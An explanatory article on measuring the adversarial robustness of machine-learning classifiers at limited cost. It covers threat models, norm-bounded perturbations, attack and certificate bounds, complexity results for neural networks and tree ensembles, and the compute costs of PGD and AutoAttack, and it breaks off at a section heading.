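# How to assess the adversarial robustness of machine-learning classifiers at limited cost

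## What a robustness evaluation measures and what it costs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or accounts into bots and people. Machine-learning classifiers learn the sorting rule from labelled examples. Security teams adopted them to detect spam, malware and network intrusions because the older method, comparing inputs with signatures of known attacks, fails when attackers vary their material slightly. But a machine-learning classifier assumes that the inputs it meets in use come from the same source as its training examples, and people who profit from its errors can deliberately make that assumption false. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap".

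Researchers call this evasion, and they call an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong an adversarial example. How robust a classifier is comes down to how large, or how expensive, the smallest successful alteration is. (Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate subject.)

Neither ordinary test accuracy nor accuracy under random noise is a good guide to robustness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) distorted images of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Distortions of about 0.06 computed against that classifier reduced its accuracy to zero. Random testing also misses rare failures, which an attacker can search for deliberately. Carlini, Athalye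 and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The problem became famous with neural networks, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning suits adversarial settings at all, and sorted attacks by whether they happen during or after training. Other researchers disguised hostile network packets as normal traffic to get them past intrusion detectors. Most of this work dealt with a single application and used its own criteria, until a 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues set out a general procedure. The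 evaluator states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, computes the best attack under those assumptions, measures the damage, then repeats the process with a stronger attacker.

Two papers from 2013 widened the field. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent (small steps in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest) to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Inserting fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, according to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), which also credits the work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable. In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing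 Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that linear classifiers also have this weakness, which many readers had taken for a flaw of deep networks. Linear classifiers are convenient here because one can calculate the smallest successful change by hand.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

No figure for robustness means anything without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

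Attackers have different goals. Someone who spreads malware needs a malicious file to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite error. Biggio and colleagues (2013) add that a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly, so a careful attacker aims for a confident error. Causing one takes a larger change to the input. Two evaluations that require different levels of confidence therefore measure different quantities, even on the same classifier.

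A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker with knowledge between these two may train a substitute model on similar data and test changes to inputs on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker by default, following the principle from cryptography that a defence shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its design. Robustness to a white-box attacker carries over to a black-box one, but the converse doesn't hold. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "black-box" attacker always knows something. For example, an attacker trying to evade a malware detector must at least know which kind of features it uses, because inserting code that never runs does nothing against a detector that watches how programs behave.

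Capabilities are usually a limit on the size of the change. Write δ for the difference between the altered and the original input. Four measures are common:

- ℓ0 counts the features that changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

An evaluation that allows perturbations of size up to ε in the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker change every pixel of an image by at most ε. A spammer who can change only a limited number of words faces something closer to an ℓ0 limit. A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is at most its ℓ2 norm, which is at most its ℓ1 norm, so for a given ε the ℓ∞ limit allows the widest range of perturbations of the three.

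### From one input to a curve

For an input x with true class y, the quantity to find is the smallest change that makes the classifier F err:

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

where x + δ must still be a valid input. Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of the n test inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, r(x_i) > \varepsilon \,\right].$$

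The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation has r = 0 and never counts, so ρ(0) is plain accuracy. Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve, which never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve this way. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots the error instead, so its curves rise.

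A single point on the curve can mislead, because which of two classifiers looks more robust can depend on the perturbation size chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a toy example of two classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. At perturbation size ε, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 2ε, the first drops to 0% and the second stays at 50%.

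The choice of norm also affects the curve. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve. With a curved boundary, its shape can change. In their example, all points lie at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps at a single value, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same points change in steps.

Distance in a norm is only one way to price a change. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, replace it with a general cost C(x, x′) and search only the set V(x) of inputs that the attacker can actually produce from x:

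$$c^*(x) = \min_{x' \in V(x)} C(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x') \neq y.$$

This c* is the minimal adversarial cost. The cost C may be a number of edits or a sum of money. When C is a norm and every nearby point is allowed, c* is r(x).

Researchers disagree to some extent about how far results measured in norms apply to realistic attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness in a norm doesn't imply robustness to such attackers, but hold that a lack of it almost certainly implies vulnerability to them. Kulynych and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second claim. The nearest point across a bot detector's decision boundary may describe an account that nobody could create, so the norm would make evasion look easier than it is. The inference from a lack of robustness in a norm to real vulnerability seems safe for images, where nearly every nearby point is a possible picture,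 but much weaker for accounts or programs.

### Bounds from above and from below

Take a classifier with two features that flags an input whenever

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3$$

is above zero, and the flagged input x = (3, 1), for which f = 9 + 4 − 3 = 10. To get through, the attacker has to bring the score down by 10. How far a change of size 1 can lower it depends on the norm. In ℓ2 the best move is straight against the weights (3, 4), and it lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5. In ℓ∞ both features may move by 1, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. In ℓ1 the attacker does best to spend everything on the feature with the larger weight, for a drop of 4. This largest drop per unit of change is the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖\*, and so for any linear classifier

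$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|^{*}}.$$

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest successful change | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (3, −1.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (1.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (1.57, −0.43) |

At each of these points f is zero and the input passes. (In ℓ0 the answer is 1, since changing x2 alone is enough.)

Neural networks have no such formula, and finding the exact minimum for them is hard in general. So suppose the evaluator doesn't know that the ℓ2 minimum is 2 and has two tools that work without that value.

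The first is an attack, a search for an input that passes. Suppose it lowers x1 by 2.1 and x2 by 0.94. The score is now −0.06, so the input passes, and the change has an ℓ2 size of about 2.3. The smallest successful change can therefore be no larger than that. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the true minimum in the same way.

The second tool is a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the classifier's prediction on a given input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the certified radius as the largest change size for which the prediction provably stays the same. If that radius is 1.6, any successful change must be larger than 1.6, so the radius is a lower bound on the size of a successful change.

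The certificate and the attack show that the true minimum lies between 1.6 and 2.3. The formula gives its exact value, 2.0, so the attack overshot by 0.3 (its optimality gap) and the certificate fell short by 0.4. Without the formula, the evaluator would know only that the attack overshot by at most 0.7. A better attack would lower the upper bound of 2.3, and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound of 1.6.

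A failed attack proves nothing about whether an input is robust, and neither does a failure to certify it, though people are much more tempted to read a failed attack as good news. Suppose the smallest change that causes a misclassification has size 2, and the attack finds nothing within the allowed size. The input is vulnerable if the evaluation allows changes up to 2.1 and robust if it allows only 1.9, but the evaluator sees the same result in both cases. A certificate that covers changes only up to 1.6 does not settle either case.

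Even when several attacks all fail, changes that fool the classifier may still exist. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) reports an unusual test in which a mathematical argument, made without any attack, put an upper bound on the smallest successful change for each of 20 inputs. The bounds averaged 0.40, and all were below 1, the value at which such a bound becomes uninformative. Successful changes therefore existed for all 20 inputs, but random search and two gradient-based attacks found none. Quantum classifiers are a niche, but the same reasoning applies to other classifiers.

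Over a whole test set, robust accuracy lies between the two kinds of bound. If the classifier misclassifies 45 of 100 inputs, either unmodified or under attack, and certificates cover another 30, then robust accuracy on those 100 inputs is between 30% and 55%, with 25 inputs undecided. An evaluation that ran only attacks would report 55%. Scionis and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks built on attacks alone, because a high figure doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

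### The attacker's cost and the evaluator's cost

The size of the change an attacker must make to an input does not determine how much computation an evaluator needs to find that size. In the example, the attacker needs a change of 2, and the evaluator found this with one division. For a neural network, the attacker might also need a change of 2, but establishing this could take the evaluator days of computation or prove impossible.

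The effort and resources an attack requires can determine whether it happens at all. When spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2006, filter designers responded with new detectors, and the volume later fell. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues leaves open whether the detectors caused the decline, since image spam also took more time to make and more bandwidth to send. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, treats the size of the certified region as a reliable proxy for the attacker's effort. That is reasonable where effort grows with distance, but otherwise the proxy has the same problem as it does with bot accounts.

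The amount of computation also matters because an evaluator who stops early reports a bound that is too high. If the search ends at 2.3, the classifier looks 15% harder to evade than it is. A real attacker may continue past that point. Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

Evaluators measure the effort of an evaluation in at least five units, including passes, queries and solver time. A pass is one forward or backward computation through the model, and is the usual unit for white-box attacks (Scionis and colleagues also count passes, but call them queries). Strictly, a query is one input submitted to a classifier whose internals the evaluator can't see. Carlini and colleagues say that on common image benchmarks, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 iterations, and that it is not unusual for black-box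 attacks to need more than 100,000 queries. Exact certification methods take solver time, and can run out of it before they return an answer.

The compute an evaluation needs grows in proportion to the number of test inputs. One check that Carlini and colleagues suggest is random search on about a hundred inputs with a few hundred thousand samples each, which takes tens of millions of forward passes. Testing fewer inputs saves money but makes the result less precise. With 100 inputs and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The same tradeoff applies to certificates, because each one covers only the input it was computed for.

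An evaluation also takes expert time. Carlini and colleagues, two of whom worked on a well-known 2018 re-examination of published defences, report that re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

These items are hard to combine into one meaningful figure, even with a dollar price on each, because their units provide different things. A backward pass returns a gradient, which shows how to change every feature at once, while a query may return only a label, so a thousand backward passes aren't equivalent to a thousand queries. An hour of solver time may settle an input conclusively or leave it unresolved. Counts of search steps don't translate into hours either. When Kulynych and colleagues compared two procedures for finding the minimum-cost evasion of a bot detector, one examined up to 32 times fewer candidates but was slower on some accounts, which they attributed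 to their Python code.

Expert time is the hardest resource to replace. A standard attack with its default settings can fail against a new defence because the defence makes the gradient unreliable, and running the attack for ten times as many passes may not help. An expert has to find the cause and write an attack that gets around it.

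## Why exact evaluation is hard in general, and where it is easy

An evaluator with full access to a linear classifier can compute the smallest successful change directly with one division, without using attacks or certificates. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for neural networks or large groups of decision trees, and complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that one exists.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size (polynomial time). P is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked fast, even if finding the proof takes much longer. Deciding whether an input has an adversarial example within distance ε is in NP, because one forward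 pass is enough to confirm such an example. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

Proving that an input has no adversarial example is harder than proving that it has one. The evaluator can always check a successful attack quickly, but a proof of robustness must account for every allowed change. Nobody knows a general way to keep such a proof short, so it may be enormous.

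### How a formula becomes a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying properties of neural networks is hard. The proof covers networks of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any input to such a network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. The proof works by translating logical formulas from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

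A smaller formula is enough to show the idea. Take three clauses: "x1 or x2", "not x1 or x3", and "not x2 or x3". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one ReLU unit that outputs 1 when the clause fails:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3).$$

Suppose a bot detector has these three yes-or-no features and flags an account whenever f is above zero. The account starts at (0, 0, 0).

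| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Features changed | Failed clauses, f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | flagged |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | flagged |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | passes |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | passes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | passes |

The adversarial examples are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Changing any one feature leaves the score at 1, so a search that makes one change at a time and keeps whatever improves the score has nothing to guide it. Trying every input is easy with three features, which give only eight inputs, but infeasible with a hundred, which give about 10^30. Formulas with two terms per clause, like this one, can be solved quickly by other methods. The hard ones are 3-SAT formulas, which have three terms per clause and so put one more term inside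 each unit. An evaluator who could quickly find adversarial examples for every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula.

The translation breaks if features may take any value between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all three units output 0 and the account passes, even though 0.5 is neither true nor false and so the point is not a satisfying assignment. Katz and colleagues added a component meant to exclude such values, but at 0.5 it outputs 0, which their condition permits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, including this one. The earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), describes another flaw, which is that the argument for membership in NP relied on guessing real numbers with no limit on their length. The result still holds in a stronger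 form, with NP-hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, deals with fractional values neatly. Extra units reward features for being close to 0 or 1, so that rounding every feature never lowers the output g. For a formula with m clauses of three terms each,

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m - u}{3},$$

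where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Start with every feature at 0.5, where g is −m/6, and allow changes of up to 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. If the classifier changes its answer at a value of g between (m − 1)/3 and m/3, an adversarial example exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

Hardness for arbitrary linear constraints doesn't imply hardness for robustness, which uses only constraints of a particular form. But in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether an ℓ∞ attack on a ReLU classifier can succeed is NP-complete, and extended the result to other ℓp norms. They assume that inputs have a fixed size and precision, as image files do. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification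 in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic is instead PSPACE-complete when the specification constrains individual bits. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers think it is much larger.

### Approximate answers and tree ensembles

Approximating the smallest perturbation to within a guaranteed error is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation on every ReLU network with n neurons. The o(1) term vanishes as n grows, and ln 10,000 is about 9. The limit applies to both upper and lower bounds, because dividing an upper bound by its guaranteed factor gives a lower bound.

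Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version, each input feature stands for a set and each hidden unit for an element. A unit switches on when at least one feature whose set contains its element is on, and the output becomes positive only when all units are on. The smallest number of features an attacker must switch on therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, which earlier work had shown to be hard even to approximate. The version for real-valued inputs counts the maximum of several values as a single neuron. Building those maxima out of ReLUs takes more neurons, so the constant in front of ln n would shrink, though the limit would still grow logarithmically. The theorem covers only ℓ1.

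Fraud and malware detectors often use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned each of m clauses into a tree with tests such as x1 > 0.5. The leaf for a failed clause holds −m and every other leaf holds +1. If all clauses hold, the total is m, and if one fails, it is −m + (m − 1) = −1. Fractional inputs don't cause problems, because the thresholds turn every value into a yes or a no.

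Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a positive score, at any distance, is NP-complete, so the result doesn't depend on how one measures change. Evaluators can usually avoid this problem because their test data contain inputs from both classes. But checking whether a tree ensemble is robust within a given radius is still NP-hard for any norm, according to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024).

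### Attacking, training and checking at run time

An attacker looks for one altered input that fools the model, while someone training a robust model looks for parameters for which no altered input does. The trainer's question has the form "is there a … such that for all …", like asking in chess whether some move leaves the opponent without a good reply. Problems of this form make up the class Σ2P. Even with a machine that solved any NP problem instantly, the trainer could check only one set of parameters per step and would still have to search through the possible parameters. Most researchers conjecture that the hardest problems in Σ2P are strictly harder than anything in NP.

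Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust is Σ2P-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. They offer this as a reason attackers keep breaking published defences.

The theorem is solid, but it only modestly supports that explanation. It allows the problem to restrict which parameters count as valid. Without a restriction the theorem would fail, because a network with all weights at zero gives the same answer everywhere and is perfectly robust. In the proof, the valid parameters are zeros and ones that represent the truth values of some of a formula's variables, and the network's structure encodes the formula. Ordinary training searches a very different space. A defence tested only with weak attacks would also fail, however easy or hard the training problem was. The result changes little for an evaluator, who receives a finished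 model. Marro and Lombardi also show that attacking a classifier that runs in polynomial time is never harder than NP.

The asymmetry reverses if the defender checks each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's demonstration, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags the input if any point within ε is classified differently. If an attacker moves a genuine input x by at most ε to a point x′ that the classifier labels differently, the check flags x′ because x lies within ε of it. An attacker who can move x farther than ε must find a misclassified x′ with no differently classified point within ε. This problem again has the form "is there … such that for all …", and Marro and Lombardi prove it Σ2P-complete, whereas running the check is only NP-hard.

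The attacker now has the kind of problem that the trainer had before. The defence still takes a lot of work, because it runs an exact search on every input, including unaltered ones, and sends each flagged input to a slower model or a person. It also flags unaltered inputs that are close to the boundary. The reversal doesn't make every model hard to attack. For the linear classifier in the earlier example, Counter-Attack with ε = 1 would raise the smallest successful ℓ2 change from 2 to just over 3, and an attacker could still calculate it in one line. Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

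### Models with a fast exact method

In linear models, the simplest case, each feature pushes the score in one direction regardless of the others. A linear model therefore can't treat heavy posting as suspicious in new accounts and reassuring in old ones, unless someone adds a feature for the combination. The loss of accuracy depends on how much such combinations matter in each application's data.

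A single decision tree can represent combinations of features and is still easy to evaluate. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by a range for each feature. For each leaf that gives a different answer, the evaluator computes how far each feature must move to enter the box. The distance to the nearest box is the smallest change that alters the prediction. If a leaf requires x1 above 0.5 and x2 at most 0.3, each feature of an input at (0.2, 0.6) must move by 0.3 or slightly more, for a distance of about 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 0.6 in ℓ1. The work is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. But single trees usually predict less accurately than ensembles, which is why practitioners combine trees.

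For ensembles of decision stumps (trees with a single split), whether exact evaluation is easy depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every feature can move by the full ε regardless of the others, so the evaluator can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives an exact method that takes on the order of T log T steps for T stumps. Under an ℓ1 limit, the changes to all features must sum to at most ε, so the features can't be treated separately. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 8 and ε is 1.0. Moving feature A by 0.6 lowers the score by 7, while moving B or C by 0.5 lowers it by 5 each. A lowers the score most per unit of change, but moving it leaves only 0.4, which is too little for B or C, so the attacker can succeed only by moving B and C together.

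Choosing which features to change within a perturbation limit is a knapsack problem, and *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses this to prove that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every ℓp norm with finite p > 0. Knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems, though, and the same paper gives a polynomial-time check that is sound but incomplete. Under ℓ0, every changed feature counts equally, so changing the features with the largest effect is optimal. Like linear models, stump ensembles can't represent interactions between features, because their scores add up feature by feature, though each feature's effect can rise and fall as its value increases.

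Another option is to train an ensemble that is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to lie more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's budget. Changing one feature within that budget can then affect the path through at most one tree. If the trees decide by majority vote, the evaluator can analyse them one by one and combine the results in polynomial time. For boosted ensembles, which add up scores instead, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* finds that verification remains NP-hard despite the spacing when the attack is measured in an Lp norm with finite p, although there are algorithms that are fast as long as the numbers involved stay small.

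The spacing rule limits what the ensemble can learn. If features run from 0 to 1 and k is 0.05, at most ten trees can use any one feature. A yes-or-no feature that the attacker can flip can appear in only one tree. This limit probably reduces accuracy most when a few features carry most of the information.

Restricting the attacker can also make exact evaluation easy. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who covers part of an image with a patch of uniform colour. The output of a binarized network (one with two-valued weights and activations) stays constant over ranges of the patch's colour, which allows a polynomial-time check. The guarantee covers only this kind of attack.

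Exact evaluation often remains hard even when a network is small in one respect. With a single hidden layer and few inputs, one can list every point where the output could reach its maximum. For 32 hidden units and three inputs, Soltanalian had 8,436 candidates to check, but with 20 inputs there would be about 3 × 10^17. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the exponent in any method's running time must grow with the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks. For networks that run repeatedly on their own output, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that robust verification is NP-hard even at a width of four units.

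### From the worst case to trained models

NP-hardness means only that, if P ≠ NP, no single method is fast and exact on every model. Most trained models could still be easy to evaluate exactly. The networks in the hardness proofs were built to encode formulas rather than trained on data.

Some trained models have proved manageable. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Treating every ReLU as either on or off would give 2^300 cases, but their solver could ignore many of the units. Weng and colleagues report that a single input on a network of that size can still take hours. Kantchelian and colleagues warned that common learning methods may well produce ensembles that are easy to evade, and they found optimal evasions in acceptable time for all the common models they tried. Approximation also tends to work better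 than the theory guarantees. On small networks, the fast lower bounds of Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum, and Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks overshot it by only a few per cent on average.

A proof by Soltanalian suggests that hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the noise of training would destroy. When random noise is added to every weight and bias at a level of 2^−11 (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1), no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless NP problems have fast randomised methods. The proof uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. The network's output then clears or misses the threshold by 1/60 (about 0.017) per clause, while the noise shifts it by less than 0.01 per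 clause on average, so the noise almost never changes whether the network is safe.

This is a technical report, and Soltanalian used language models heavily in exploring the proof, so it needs more checking than an established theorem. If the proof holds, it removes one reason for optimism, but the starting networks are still chosen to be as hard as possible, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones. Size is not a reliable guide to difficulty either, since a stump ensemble with thousands of trees is easy to evaluate exactly in ℓ∞, while a much smaller network can encode a hard formula. To learn how hard a particular trained network is, an evaluator usually has to run an exact solver with a time limit on a sample of inputs.

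## Attacks at a fixed perturbation size, and how they mislead

Exact solvers are too slow for most trained networks, so evaluators usually pick one perturbation size ε, attack every test input, and report the share of inputs on which the attack finds no change of size ε or smaller that causes a misclassification. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy at ε, and a weak attack can leave it far above the true value.

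### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made popular in 2017. The attack needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one step under an ℓ∞ limit as

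$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Computing the gradient ∇L takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient shows whether raising each feature would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the magnitude, so every feature moves by the same step size α. Under ℓ∞, this raises the loss the most for a small step, for the same reason that moving both features worked best against the linear detector. The projection Π then pulls any feature that is more than ε away from its original value back to that limit. The attack also keeps features within their valid range.

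On the linear detector from earlier, the flagged input (3, 1) has a score of 10, and lowering both features by 1 reduces the score by 7. With ε = 1.5 and α = 0.375, the score goes from 10 to 7.375, 4.75, 2.125 and then −0.5, so the attack succeeds on the fourth step. With ε = 1.4 and α = 0.35, the score reaches 0.2 on the fourth step and stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. The attack fails, which is the correct result, since the smallest successful ℓ∞ change is about 1.43.

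In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so the search can stop at a local peak of the loss even though a successful change exists elsewhere. Evaluators therefore start from a random point within the limit and repeat the attack from several such points. An input counts as robust only if every run fails. Durgule used 20 steps of 0.25ε and three starts, or about 120 passes per input. Madry and colleagues observed that different starts end at similar losses, and argued that PGD is therefore nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack could be. The argument is reasonable for networks with informative gradients, but many defended networks don't have them.

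The fast gradient sign method of 2014 is PGD with a single step of size ε and no random start. It takes very little compute but is a poor test of robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that its inventors never meant it as a strong attack, and that many defences stop it almost completely.

### AutoAttack and its cost

PGD leaves the loss, the step size and the number of steps to the evaluator, who is often also the inventor of the defence. Croce and Hein took these choices away in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

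- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. At set checkpoints it halves the step if progress has stalled and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary and succeeds if that point lies within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that help, judging only by the classifier's output scores.

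The second loss is there because cross-entropy has a weakness. A network first computes a raw score for each class (a logit, written z) and then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 10 and 4. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no prediction, but the gap between the top two grows from 2 to 200, and the runner-up's probability falls to about e^−200, or 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. The computed gradient is then zero as well, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The difference-of-logits ratio avoids this by dividing by the spread of the logits:

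$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z(1) and z(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −(12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication, and it turns positive once the classifier errs.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each input as soon as one attack fools the classifier on it. Suppose a classifier gets 900 test inputs right. The first attack uses 200 passes on each, or 180,000 in total, and breaks 350 of them. The remaining 550 then get 1,800 more passes each, which adds 990,000. This second stage accounts for 85% of the 1.17 million passes. If only 100 inputs had survived the first attack, the whole evaluation would have taken 360,000 passes.

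Robust models are therefore the expensive ones to test. Scionis and colleagues recorded AutoAttack's average cost per input on 13 models that they had held out from the design of their own method. Under ℓ∞ it ran from 192 passes, for a model with no robust accuracy at all, to 6,691 for one with 67.8%. The relation is close to a straight line:

$$\text{passes per input} \approx 190 + 96 \times \text{robust accuracy in per cent}.$$

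This formula is a rough fit to their figures, matching all 13 within 2%. An evaluator can estimate robust accuracy by running a quick, weak attack on a few hundred images, then use the formula to estimate how many passes the full test will need. The formula also fits an independent measurement by Pan, Wu and colleagues in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025). For the most robust model they tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they counted 7,241 passes per image at a robust accuracy of 73.71%, where the formula gives 7,266.

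That evaluation took 114.6 hours on one NVIDIA V100, an older graphics card. The second-place model needed slightly fewer passes but took 177 hours, presumably because each pass is slower.

Pan and colleagues also ran the four attacks separately. These are their results for one CIFAR-10 network, with average passes per image:

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
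| APGD-CE alone | 70.36 | 378 | 378 |
| APGD-DLR alone | 67.78 | 649 | 642 |
| FAB alone | 68.26 | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square alone | 74.05 | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73 | 5,344 | 1,322 |

APGD-DLR alone comes within 0.05 points of the full set with about a fifth of the passes, and on a second network the gap was 0.04 points. Square Attack, which takes the most computation of the four, is also the weakest. On models like these, most of the computation barely changes the result. It is a safeguard for models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks, and an evaluator can't identify those models in advance.

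### One leaderboard, one perturbation size

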